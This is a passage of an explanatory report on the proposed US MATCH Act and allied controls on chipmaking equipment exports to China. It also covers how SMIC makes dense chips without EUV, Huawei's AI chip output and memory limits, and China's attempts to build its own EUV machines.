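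Under **controls on particular factories**, allies would refuse to supply or service almost anything for factories that make advanced chips, or for any factory belonging to SMIC, Huawei or several other named companies. This would include SMIC factories that make only older chips.

The bill goes well beyond the current Dutch rules, which already require a licence for all the main DUV immersion models but let the government grant one. Under the bill, the government would have to refuse licences for nearly every Chinese-owned factory. It could word its policy in its own way, because the bill accepts any policy with "the same practical effect".

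The timetable runs from the day the bill becomes law:

- **At once:** American officials start talks with the allies.
- **Day 60:** They give Congress a list of the equipment and factories covered.
- **Day 90:** They brief Congress on the talks.
- **Day 150:** The allies' deadline.
- **Day 240:** The latest possible deadline, if officials use a waiver.

If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the allies would have until 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the waiver. Officials could use the waiver only once. To do so, they would need the agreement of the defence and energy secretaries and would have to certify that the ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls.

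If the Netherlands missed the deadline, the United States would apply its own controls to listed equipment shipped from there. It could control the machines, restrict the use of their American components, or do both. It would also require an American licence to service machines in the named factories, and would normally refuse it.

The dispute is about DUV machines, and Dutch practice on EUV machines probably satisfies the bill already. But an ally has to match the controls on all the listed equipment, so if the Dutch refused to tighten the DUV rules, EUV machines would come under American licensing too. ASML would then need an American licence to sell them to China, despite the exemption that lets it ship from Veldhoven without one.

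The light source would hardly matter to this result, because the bill covers any product that contains a chip presumed to have been made with American tools, or any controlled American content, however little. The restriction on components would be a fallback if ASML or the Dutch government disputed American authority over a complete machine.

The Dutch government would also be under pressure to keep its own controls in place. American officials could lift the US controls once the Netherlands had matched them, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the Dutch had materially weakened theirs.

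### Could Cymer still send lasers to China?

ChinaTalk finds the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) too vague to tell whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep delivering lasers after ASML had to stop servicing the machines. The bill is clearer about the factories it names. It would require "comprehensive" restrictions on them, and it covers any product of US origin, which plainly includes a Cymer laser from San Diego.

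If Japan adopted matching controls, it would itself refuse export licences for Gigaphoton's lasers. Otherwise, the United States would claim authority over the lasers because of the chips or American parts inside them, and prohibit their export to the same factories.

Enforcement is much less certain. Neither version defines "comprehensive", and the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules. ChinaTalk expects the Trump administration to do no more than it must. American officials would also find it harder to monitor a Japanese company shipping lasers from Japan than exporters in San Diego.

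### How the House and Senate versions differ

ChinaTalk describes the two versions as identical in substance and different mainly in tone. The texts differ in ways that could affect the outcome.

| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers American controls on an ally's equipment | Officials cannot certify that all allies have matching controls | Officials certify that the ally has not matched them, that diplomacy has failed and that delay would harm national security |
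| Expiry | After five years | None |
| Factories of named Chinese companies | Includes factories they used to own | Covers current ownership and control |
| Volume test for treating a Chinese tool as an equivalent | "High volume", without a number | Enough to meet 75% of demand from China and the other countries covered |

The difference in the first row matters most. The House version applies the controls automatically if the allies do not act, while the Senate version first requires officials to declare that they have exhausted diplomacy and that waiting would materially undermine national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a fight with the Dutch could hesitate to sign the declaration, and the Senate text does not provide for that case.

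The Senate version's statement of principles is also friendlier to the allies, calling a diplomatic agreement the "best and most sustainable path". Both versions would have officials report to Congress on incentives for the allies, but neither specifies any.

The volume test in the last row could keep some etching or deposition tools off the list, but only if Chinese-made tools were already good enough and plentiful enough on the day the bill became law. It would not help ASML, because both versions of the bill name DUV immersion machines.

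Negotiators have since replaced an outright ban on servicing with a requirement for American permission, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site that draws partly on Bloomberg. Under the April texts, servicing already required a licence, but officials had to refuse it. If the article is right, the concession is probably that they could now grant one.

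A real chance of a licence could matter a great deal to ASML, which might then keep its service business at some Chinese factories, though on terms set by the US government.

### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

The MATCH Act had not become law by 5 December 2026. Its supporters were trying to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

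The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the MATCH Act by June, according to ChinaTalk. By mid-July lawmakers were trying to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026), but the two chambers still had to agree on a final text.

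Support grew in November after news reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said there was growing consensus on limiting chip exports. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), a Reuters report, counts the MATCH Act among at least four chip-export bills that lawmakers were pressing for.

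On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan. Faisal writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a more cautious account from Politico, which calls Scott's support a significant endorsement of measures that lawmakers "want included".

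The negotiators had not yet published the combined text, which both chambers would then have to pass and the president would have to sign. The measure looked likely to be included, but in 2025 another chip-export measure, the GAIN AI Act, was dropped from the defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

### The sponsors' case

According to the bill's opening section, China is exploiting gaps between American and allied controls. The section lists SMIC, Huawei and other companies that are trying to make advanced chips, and links their work to the Chinese military. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in April that without these tools "China can't make their own chips". If he meant all chips, he was exaggerating, because the bill leaves out some equipment and China already makes some of its own.

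The sponsors also complain of unfairness. American companies gave up service work at advanced Chinese factories on the assumption that allied companies would soon have to do the same. ASML and Tokyo Electron still do that work more than four years after the October 2022 rules. ChinaTalk writes that service work can bring in as much as a quarter of a company's income, but does not name the company.

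Another reason is that the MATCH Act would stop any president from giving up the equipment controls in a deal with Beijing. When ChinaTalk wrote in June, the Commerce Department had made no substantial change to its controls on chip equipment since December 2024, and the Trump administration had considered loosening some chip controls. ChinaTalk thinks binding the president could even help American negotiators, who could tell their Chinese counterparts that the matter was out of their hands.

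The House version of the bill would expire after five years, and either version would leave enforcement to the administration it is meant to restrain. ChinaTalk therefore overstates the controls' permanence when it calls them almost immutable.

### The Dutch and European response

The Dutch government's main objection is that the bill would apply American law abroad. According to Stanciuc, the foreign ministry told Politico that each country should set its own export rules and that measures reaching across borders were "unacceptable between partners". IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) describes this as a formal rejection of the bill on grounds of sovereignty and economic risk.

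Dutch ministers had been making the case in private for months. In June, cabinet members went to Washington for the second time in a short period to discuss the bill, and the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left the talks mainly irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November, he told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do any business in China.

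The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" while standing beside President Emmanuel Macron in Paris on 2 December (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026)). The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports that a direct appeal to Congress was announced two days later.

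The Dutch parliament also wrote to Congress, warning that the bill could undermine the technological lead Washington wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). This argument may carry more weight in Washington than an appeal to Dutch sovereignty because it addresses the sponsors' own goal.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made a similar argument in October, saying that limiting the company's sales would only make Chinese rivals develop their own machines faster. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so. Chinese toolmakers already have strong reasons to replace its equipment, and the bill could at most add to those reasons. In the meantime, Chinese factories would have fewer working machines.

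The European Commission has taken the Dutch side. On 30 November the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Sjoerdsma says the cabinet is working closely with Brussels because the bill would affect the whole EU. But the Commission could not settle the dispute by offering Washington a stricter Dutch policy, because national governments decide on export licences.

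### The money at stake

China supplied nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. ASML expects about 20% in 2026, so the bill is less dangerous to the company than it would have been a year earlier.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) still puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk. If ASML sold at the pace of its record third quarter for a year, China's 20% share would be about €9.4 billion. The estimate therefore implies that ASML could lose most of its Chinese business, which fits Sjoerdsma's warning. The loss would be smaller if officials granted service licences, or if other customers bought the machines that China could not.

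### Beijing's response

China's government denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains. A 4 December article in China's state-run People's Daily Online argues that the United States is trying to use its allies' companies because it does not control the whole supply chain for chip equipment. The sponsors' own reasoning is similar on this point. The article predicts that the policy will alienate the allies and fail.

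On 7 April, five days after the House bill appeared, China's State Council issued regulations against foreign laws that it considers unlawfully extraterritorial. The regulations allow China to take countermeasures when such laws harm its interests. If the MATCH Act passed and Beijing used these powers against companies that complied with the act, ASML could face penalties in China for stopping service and in the United States for continuing it.

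## Does keeping EUV machines out of China keep AI chips out?

Keeping EUV machines out of China has not kept AI chips out, but it has made the chips China makes weaker and more expensive. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. Together they will have less than 4% of the processing power of the chips Nvidia makes that year. Chinese companies also use Nvidia's chips, which TSMC prints in Taiwan with EUV machines. Some of those chips reach China legally, and smugglers bring in others.

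### How SMIC prints fine patterns without EUV

A DUV immersion machine can print lines 38 nm wide with 38 nm gaps between them, so a new line starts every 76 nm. Engineers call this distance the pitch. Researchers at the teardown laboratory of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, cut open a Huawei phone chip and found that the tightest wires in SMIC's newest process have a pitch of 32.5 nm (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*).

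One form of multi-patterning splits the lines between two exposures. The machine prints every second line, the factory etches those lines, and the machine then prints the missing ones between them. If the lines and gaps should each be 20 nm wide and the second exposure is 3 nm off, the gaps alternate between 17 and 23 nm, and wires on either side of a narrow gap are more likely to touch.

For its finest layers SMIC appears to use another method, which multiplies the lines without a second exposure. STEEL Team and colleagues worked out the likely steps from the chip's fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form its transistors:

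1. The machine prints lines with a pitch of 128 nm, which is easy for it.
2. The factory coats the lines with a thin film and etches the film away everywhere except on the lines' side walls.
3. It removes the original lines. Each leaves two thin walls behind, so the pitch is now 64 nm.
4. It coats the walls and repeats the process, which brings the pitch down to 32 nm.
5. The machine makes further exposures to mark where the factory should cut the lines, because a circuit needs separate pieces and not an unbroken grid.

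The film's thickness now sets the spacing, so alignment matters less for the lines, though the cuts must still land accurately. Small errors in the film also end up in the chip. SMIC's finest wires vary in width between about 21.5 and 24 nm. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, SMIC apparently now exposes some layers up to four times. The teardown suggests that SMIC does much of this patterning by repeated coating.

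All this takes time and money. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute estimate that a dozen or so layers of a 7 nm chip need double or quadruple patterning, and that Chinese factories use 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with its best EUV machines. They also estimate that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent, with a yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) as low as 20%. If each extra step spoiled 1% of the chips, 30 extra steps would spoil about a quarter of them.

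### What SMIC makes for Huawei

TSMC made Huawei's best chips until late 2020, when the US rule issued that May cut Huawei off. Huawei returned to advanced phone chips in late 2023 with the Kirin 9000s, which SMIC made on its second-generation 7 nm process, N+2. SMIC used the third generation, N+3, for the Kirin 9030 phone chip that the SemiAnalysis laboratory took apart, and Epoch AI believes that Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, is also made on N+3.

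SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre without EUV, slightly more than TSMC's N6, an older process that uses EUV. But N6 achieves its density with wires at a pitch of about 40 nm, which need only pitch doubling. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found N+3 significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, although some people describe it as a 5 nm process.

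The difference is larger in use. A low-power core in an Apple phone chip does 20% more work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Some of that advantage comes from Apple's better design rather than from finer printing.

SMIC could still make denser chips without EUV. STEEL Team and colleagues think a fourth generation could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, but several more layers would need quadruple patterning. The generation after that would probably have to move the power wiring to the back of the chip.

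### How many good chips come off a wafer

The Ascend 950 contains two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, and each measures about 400 mm². A standard formula gives the number that fit on a round wafer of diameter d, where A is the area of one die. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge:

dies per wafer ≈ π × (d/2)² / A − π × d / √(2 × A)

For a 300 mm wafer this is 176.7 − 33.3, or about 143 dies. The yield is the share of these that work. SMIC does not publish its yields, but Tom's Hardware reports a 20% yield for AI chips from Cambricon, another Chinese designer that uses SMIC. The same article gives more than 60% for test runs of TSMC's 2 nm process. The last column shows how many wafers Huawei would need for the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026.

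| Yield | Good dies per wafer | Ascend 950s per wafer | Wafers needed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29 | 14 | 6,200 |
| 60% | 86 | 43 | 2,100 |

The two yields are for different chips and processes, so the table shows a range rather than a measurement of the Ascend. The table also leaves out losses in packaging, the step that joins the dies to their memory. Still, a factory with the lower yield pays for three times as many wafers to get the same number of chips.

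Large dies have the lowest yields, because a single defect can ruin a die and a larger one is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of 137 mm² phone chips work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies from the same factory will. By the same calculation, the yield would be about 35% for a 400 mm² die and 18% for a 665 mm² die, the size Huawei used in its previous AI chip, the 910C. A wafer would then hold enough working dies for 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950 because it would now depend on SMIC.

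### How many AI chips China makes

Estimates of China's advanced chipmaking differ by more than a factor of two. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, another SemiAnalysis study, gave 45,000 wafers a month as a conservative estimate of SMIC's capacity at the end of 2025. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (February 2026) cited a Nikkei report that the whole country was producing fewer than 20,000, presumably also per month. The second figure is output rather than capacity, which may explain part of the gap.

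Fedasiuk and Torres reach a far higher number by counting machines. They estimate that the roughly 90 DUV immersion machines Chinese buyers acquired in 2024 could process several million 7 nm wafers a year. This is an upper limit because it assumes the machines run around the clock and print only advanced chips. Chinese factories also use them to make ordinary chips for cars and appliances.

The table compares the main estimates. Cambricon's figure is a target that TrendForce attributes to Bloomberg's sources.

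| What | Period | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's advanced capacity | End of 2025 | 45,000 wafers a month | Patel and colleagues |
| SMIC's advanced capacity | 2026 | 60,000 wafers a month | Patel and colleagues |
| China's advanced output | Early 2026 | Under 20,000 wafers | Nikkei |
| Huawei's AI chips | 2025 | 805,000 | Patel and colleagues |
| Huawei's AI chips | 2025 | 800,000 | Epoch AI |
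| Huawei's AI chips | 2026 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI |
| Cambricon's AI chips | 2026 | 500,000 | Bloomberg |

Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, so comparing the number of chips each company makes understates Nvidia's lead. Epoch AI converts both companies' output into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that would have the same processing power. Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the processing power of an H100. Huawei's output for 2026 comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. The gap is probably wider in practice because Huawei's software is less mature. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

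Demand for AI chips in China far exceeds supply. SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and the company raised its prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). In November it said supply would stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). Huawei recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted it could not keep up with orders.

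### Memory is the tighter limit for Huawei

An AI processor needs memory that can feed it data quickly. The best kind, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the logic dies. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all of it, and the United States has restricted its export to China since December 2024.

China anticipated the restriction and built up a stockpile. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks in it, 7 million of which Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement and the deadline for full compliance. That was enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of the stockpile in 2026.

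After that, Huawei depends mostly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, which has only begun to produce HBM. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. They calculated that SMIC could supply the logic dies for more than 5 million. By those estimates, giving SMIC an EUV machine would not have increased AI chip production that year. Chinese negotiators seem to have reached the same conclusion, since in the 2025 trade talks they asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines.

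Huawei has partly got round the shortage by using slower memory. In 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading AI models. Epoch AI now expects 750,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips to use it. Huawei designed this version, the 950PR, for the stage in which a model processes a user's request, when memory speed matters less than when the model generates its answer.

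The remaining 750,000 show how thin the supply of HBM is:

- 430,000 are older 910Cs that use up the stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025.
- 240,000 are 950DTs with Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 are 950DTs with HBM smuggled in 2026, a number that Epoch AI calls highly speculative.

DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 of the 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half the estimated production for 2026.

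Some doubt that memory is the main problem. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint than the skill of China's chip designers. Memory and SMIC's capacity can both be limits. Huawei gets priority for SMIC's wafers and runs short of memory, while smaller designers may struggle to get wafers at all. If Nikkei's figure of under 20,000 wafers is closer to the truth, SMIC could not have made the dies for 5 million Ascends.

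### Chips from abroad

China does not have to make all its AI chips, and foreign ones are better. Leading Chinese AI companies still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use Chinese chips mainly to run the finished models. These companies get foreign computing power in four ways.

Nvidia can sell some chips to China with American permission. Washington has argued over which ones, first the H20, which was weakened to comply with the export rules, and then the much stronger H200. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that a recent change in US policy cuts the performance gap between the chips the rules block and those they allow from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are still not directly available in China.

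A few shipments of H200s could add substantially to China's supply of AI chips. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 and more memory, so 100,000 of them would equal more than a tenth of Huawei's production for 2026. The bills on AI chips that Congress is considering alongside the MATCH Act could therefore affect China's supply much sooner than the MATCH Act would.

According to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, Nvidia's most advanced chips still reach China illegally "in modest quantities". Those quantities may still be large relative to China's own production. Nvidia's average chip in 2026 has the computing power of nearly four H100s, so about 225,000 Nvidia chips, less than 4% of the company's production, would match Huawei's entire AI chip output for the year.

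Chips are easy to divert because they pass through many companies. Nvidia sells to server builders and distributors, which sell to resellers worldwide. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the American server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that they sent servers to China and fooled inspectors with non-working replicas that carried the right labels and serial numbers.

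Huawei could not order from TSMC directly, but it bought about $500 million worth of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through another company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei got more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way, enough for about 1.45 million 910C chips, which use two dies each. These dies supported most of Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025, so its output in those years is weak evidence of what SMIC can produce.

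This supply may not have depended on EUV, because TSMC introduced EUV only in a later version of its 7 nm process, and Huawei's wafers could have come from the earlier one. Huawei evaded the rule against supplying it, not the controls on EUV machines. Patel and colleagues also believe that Huawei had a data-centre processor made on TSMC's 5 nm process, which does use EUV.

A Chinese company can rent Nvidia chips in a data centre in another country and use them over the internet. The chips never enter China, so the rental doesn't appear in trade figures. Avellar and Grunewald describe American export rules on this kind of access as a future possibility.

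The American light source gives Washington no control over any of these routes. TSMC's machines are already legally in Taiwan, and they print a chip the same way wherever it ends up. US officials control the finished chip through rules about its performance, buyer and destination. Foreign direct product rules extend those controls to chips made in Taiwan, and they would still apply if every light source came from Japan.

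### Has the ban held China back?

The strongest evidence that keeping EUV machines out of China has limited its ability to make AI chips is SMIC's lag behind TSMC. SMIC's best process in mass production has half the transistor density of the TSMC process Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a twofold lead until at least 2030. Without EUV, SMIC pays more for each process improvement and gets fewer working chips. Epoch AI concludes that export controls have made it "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei to compete.

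Soon after SMIC's chip appeared in a Huawei phone, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) wrote in SemiAnalysis's *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that the controls were clearly failing. Two years later, Patel and colleagues, again writing for SemiAnalysis, found the controls effective in limiting China's production. The first judgement was about whether SMIC could make a 7 nm chip at all, and the second was about how many AI chips China could make. The second is the more useful test because training and running AI models takes very large numbers of chips.

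But these verdicts cover all the controls together, including those on memory, other chipmaking tools and Huawei's access to TSMC. A rough calculation shows how much difference EUV machines alone might have made. In 2026 the Ascend 950s account for about 540,000 of Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents. If SMIC could match TSMC's density and each 950 became twice as powerful, with the same memory, Huawei's total would rise to about 1.4 million, or 6% of Nvidia's output instead of 4%.

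The real effect could be larger, because EUV would also save electricity and improve yields. It could also be smaller, because SMIC would have needed years of practice with the machines, and since 2022 it has lacked some of the American tools it would have used alongside them.

The opposing case is that the controls mainly pushed China to replace foreign technology, and there is plenty of evidence that it is doing so. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the two companies are set to dominate the market for AI servers as Nvidia retreats. Some analysts expect Chinese AI chips to supply 90% of the domestic market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Huawei has had to develop its own chip-design software. It also plans to stack logic dies, which fits in more transistors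 without printing finer features, but the first Ascend chip made this way is not due until 2030.

The know-how is also spreading, so controls on SMIC alone will matter less. STEEL Team and colleagues write that SMIC is licensing its two newest 7 nm processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, because the government told it to. Hua Hong should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

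SMIC's net profit also more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes industry observers who call the move to domestic chips irreversible whatever Washington does. They may be right about the direction, but a market share of 90% is compatible with a severe shortage if other suppliers have been shut out, and price rises of 60% are a sign of a shortage.

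The argument also conflates replacing Nvidia's chips with replacing ASML's machines. Huawei replaced Nvidia in China because of American rules on chips and Beijing's wish for self-sufficiency, and an EUV machine at SMIC would have helped it do so faster. The EUV ban encourages China to develop its own lithography machines, but any harm to the West from that would come in the future. For AI chips, the evidence suggests that the ban has slowed China down, slightly at first and increasingly since.

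### Why the effect comes late

Blocking an EUV machine reduces chip supply only years later. SMIC would have had its machine installed by mid-2020. Its engineers would then have had to develop a manufacturing process around it, and turning a wafer into a finished AI chip takes about another five months. The Dutch decision of 2019 could therefore hardly have reduced China's chip supply before 2021 or 2022. SMIC could have learned to use EUV with one machine but could not have supplied Huawei with it, so the larger loss is the machines SMIC would have ordered next.

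The delay also helps China. The DUV immersion machines it bought in 2024 are still adding capacity, which is one reason Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to reach 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027. If allied governments stopped all sales now, the machines already installed would keep printing chips, at least while someone could service them. Controls on memory worked faster, but the stockpile still delayed their effect by more than a year. Only a ban on the chips themselves takes effect almost at once, and a new licence can reverse it just as quickly.

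Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that lithography will matter more as China's memory shortage eases. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much processing power from each gigabyte. By 2028 Nvidia's lead in memory supply should shrink to 11 times, while its lead in processing power per gigabyte grows to nine times. Finer printing is one cause of the per-gigabyte lead, along with larger packages and stacked dies.

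In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Doubling the density of its chips would add another 12 to 18 million that year, compared with the half a million or so it would add in 2026.

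## Can the American light source be copied or replaced?

Chinese engineers have copied enough of an EUV machine to make EUV light, but not yet to make chips with it. If they succeed in making chips, China will no longer need the parts made in San Diego, and the US government will lose whatever leverage it gets from withholding them. ASML could end its dependence on San Diego by moving the work out of California. An American start-up wants to replace the tin light source with a particle accelerator.

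### The prototype in Shenzhen

A team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). Two people who knew about the project said that former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. The engineers tried to match their size and failed, then made the prototype many times larger to increase its power. It fills nearly an entire factory floor.

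In December 2025 the machine was generating EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The Chinese government wants working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Either date would mean faster progress than ASML made. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working prototype of the technology in 2001 and that the first commercial chips followed in 2019.

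The project got much of its knowledge by hiring people, including recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers, some of whom work under false names. Lin Nan, who once headed light source technology at ASML, went to the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, where his team filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. ASML has found it hard to stop know-how from leaving. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but the engineer filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing.

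The team gets some of the prototype's parts by salvaging older ASML machines and buying suppliers' components through resale markets, sometimes using intermediaries to hide the buyer. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk. Salvage can supply one prototype, but equipping a factory with dozens of machines would require Chinese companies to make every part.

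All of this comes from anonymous sources, and the Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters. Later reports describe little change. In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described a prototype that had produced no chips, and a mid-2026 news report carried by Euronext, the stock exchange operator, described the machine as years from production.

### How Chinese light sources compare with ASML's

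Reuters gave no power figure for the Shenzhen machine. The best recent figure comes from a separate prototype source that Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, unveiled in October 2026. That source produces 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). The company claims that 90% of the components are Chinese and promises a commercial version in three to five years.

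ASML's strongest source in industrial use produces 600 watts, 40 times as much. With its 250-watt source of 2018, ASML's machine exposed 125 wafers an hour. At 15 watts, each exposure would take about 17 times as long, so by a rough calculation the same machine would expose about ten wafers an hour. This assumes that both companies measure the power at the same point in the machine.

Langdao Silex calls its system "LPP", the usual abbreviation for laser-produced plasma, which is also ASML's method. Lin's team in Shanghai uses a variant with a solid-state laser, which is more compact and wastes less electricity than the large carbon dioxide laser it replaces. In 2025 the team reported converting 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, compared with the usual 5 or 6% for sources of ASML's type. That is a respectable laboratory result, but it won't be of much use to a factory until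 someone builds a powerful enough laser.

| Source | Stage | Power | Conversion efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, High NA machines | In industrial use | 600 W | About 5–6% is usual for the type |
| ASML, next generation | Demonstrated; mass production by 2030 | 1,000 W | Not published |
| Langdao Silex | Prototype | 15 W | Not known |
| Lin's team, Shanghai | Laboratory experiment | Not comparable | 3.42% |

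Other Chinese groups avoid ASML's method. Researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology make the plasma with an electric discharge, which removes the need for a big laser but wears away the electrodes and is hard to scale up. Physicists at Tsinghua University in Beijing want to get EUV light from electrons circling in a storage ring. They and German partners demonstrated the principle in Berlin in 2021, though at wavelengths far longer than EUV.

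Some specialists think the announcements are partly political. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV researcher at Hanyang University in Seoul, said China may want to persuade Washington that export restrictions are pointless. He recalled that China caused a stir with a DUV machine a few years ago, but he has yet to hear of it in mass production. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, pointed to a financial motive, since state-backed projects have to show results and a prototype attracts funding.

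That is a good reason to be sceptical of Langdao Silex's timetable. It explains the Shenzhen project less well, because the people running that project gave staff false identity cards to keep it secret.

### From EUV light to working chips

Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that China will have made "meaningful progress" if its light source is powerful and reliable and does not cause too much contamination. A laboratory can demonstrate power in a short run. Reliability and low contamination are harder to demonstrate, because a chip factory needs the source to run day and night for months, and flying tin gradually dirties the collector mirror.

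Even a perfect light source would not be enough without better optics. The people who spoke to Reuters said the Shenzhen machine lags mainly because its builders cannot get optics like those from Zeiss. A research institute in Changchun fed the light into the prototype's optical system, which made the machine operational, but the optics still need a lot of work.

Small flaws in the mirrors matter because they multiply. A good EUV mirror reflects about 70% of the light that reaches it, and the light bounces roughly ten times, counting the mask, between the source and the wafer:

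0.70¹⁰ ≈ 2.8% of the light arrives

0.60¹⁰ ≈ 0.6% of the light arrives

Mirrors that reflected a hypothetical 60% would deliver about a fifth as much light, so the source would have to be almost five times as powerful to compensate. The mirrors must also form a sharp image, and the stages must align each layer accurately.

China's record with DUV machines suggests that volume production will take a long time. James puts Chinese lithography production at five machines a year, against ASML's 130. Those machines are an older kind that doesn't need a vacuum, tin or EUV mirrors.

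ASML took eight years to get from its one-watt prototype in 2010 to volume production in 2018. At the same pace, the Shenzhen machine would reach volume production in about 2033. China could be faster because it has a working example to copy, as Koch points out, or slower because it has to replace Zeiss as well as Cymer. The experts Jo consulted doubt that China can develop a viable machine within the next decade. Reuters' sources are more optimistic, but their 2030 date is for working chips from a prototype, which could come years before affordable chips in large numbers.

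Chinese engineers can already make some EUV light, but the German mirrors seem to be holding them up. If that continues, the light source will stop being an obstacle to China before the optics do, which would be a problem for American influence.

### Did an ASML machine reach China?

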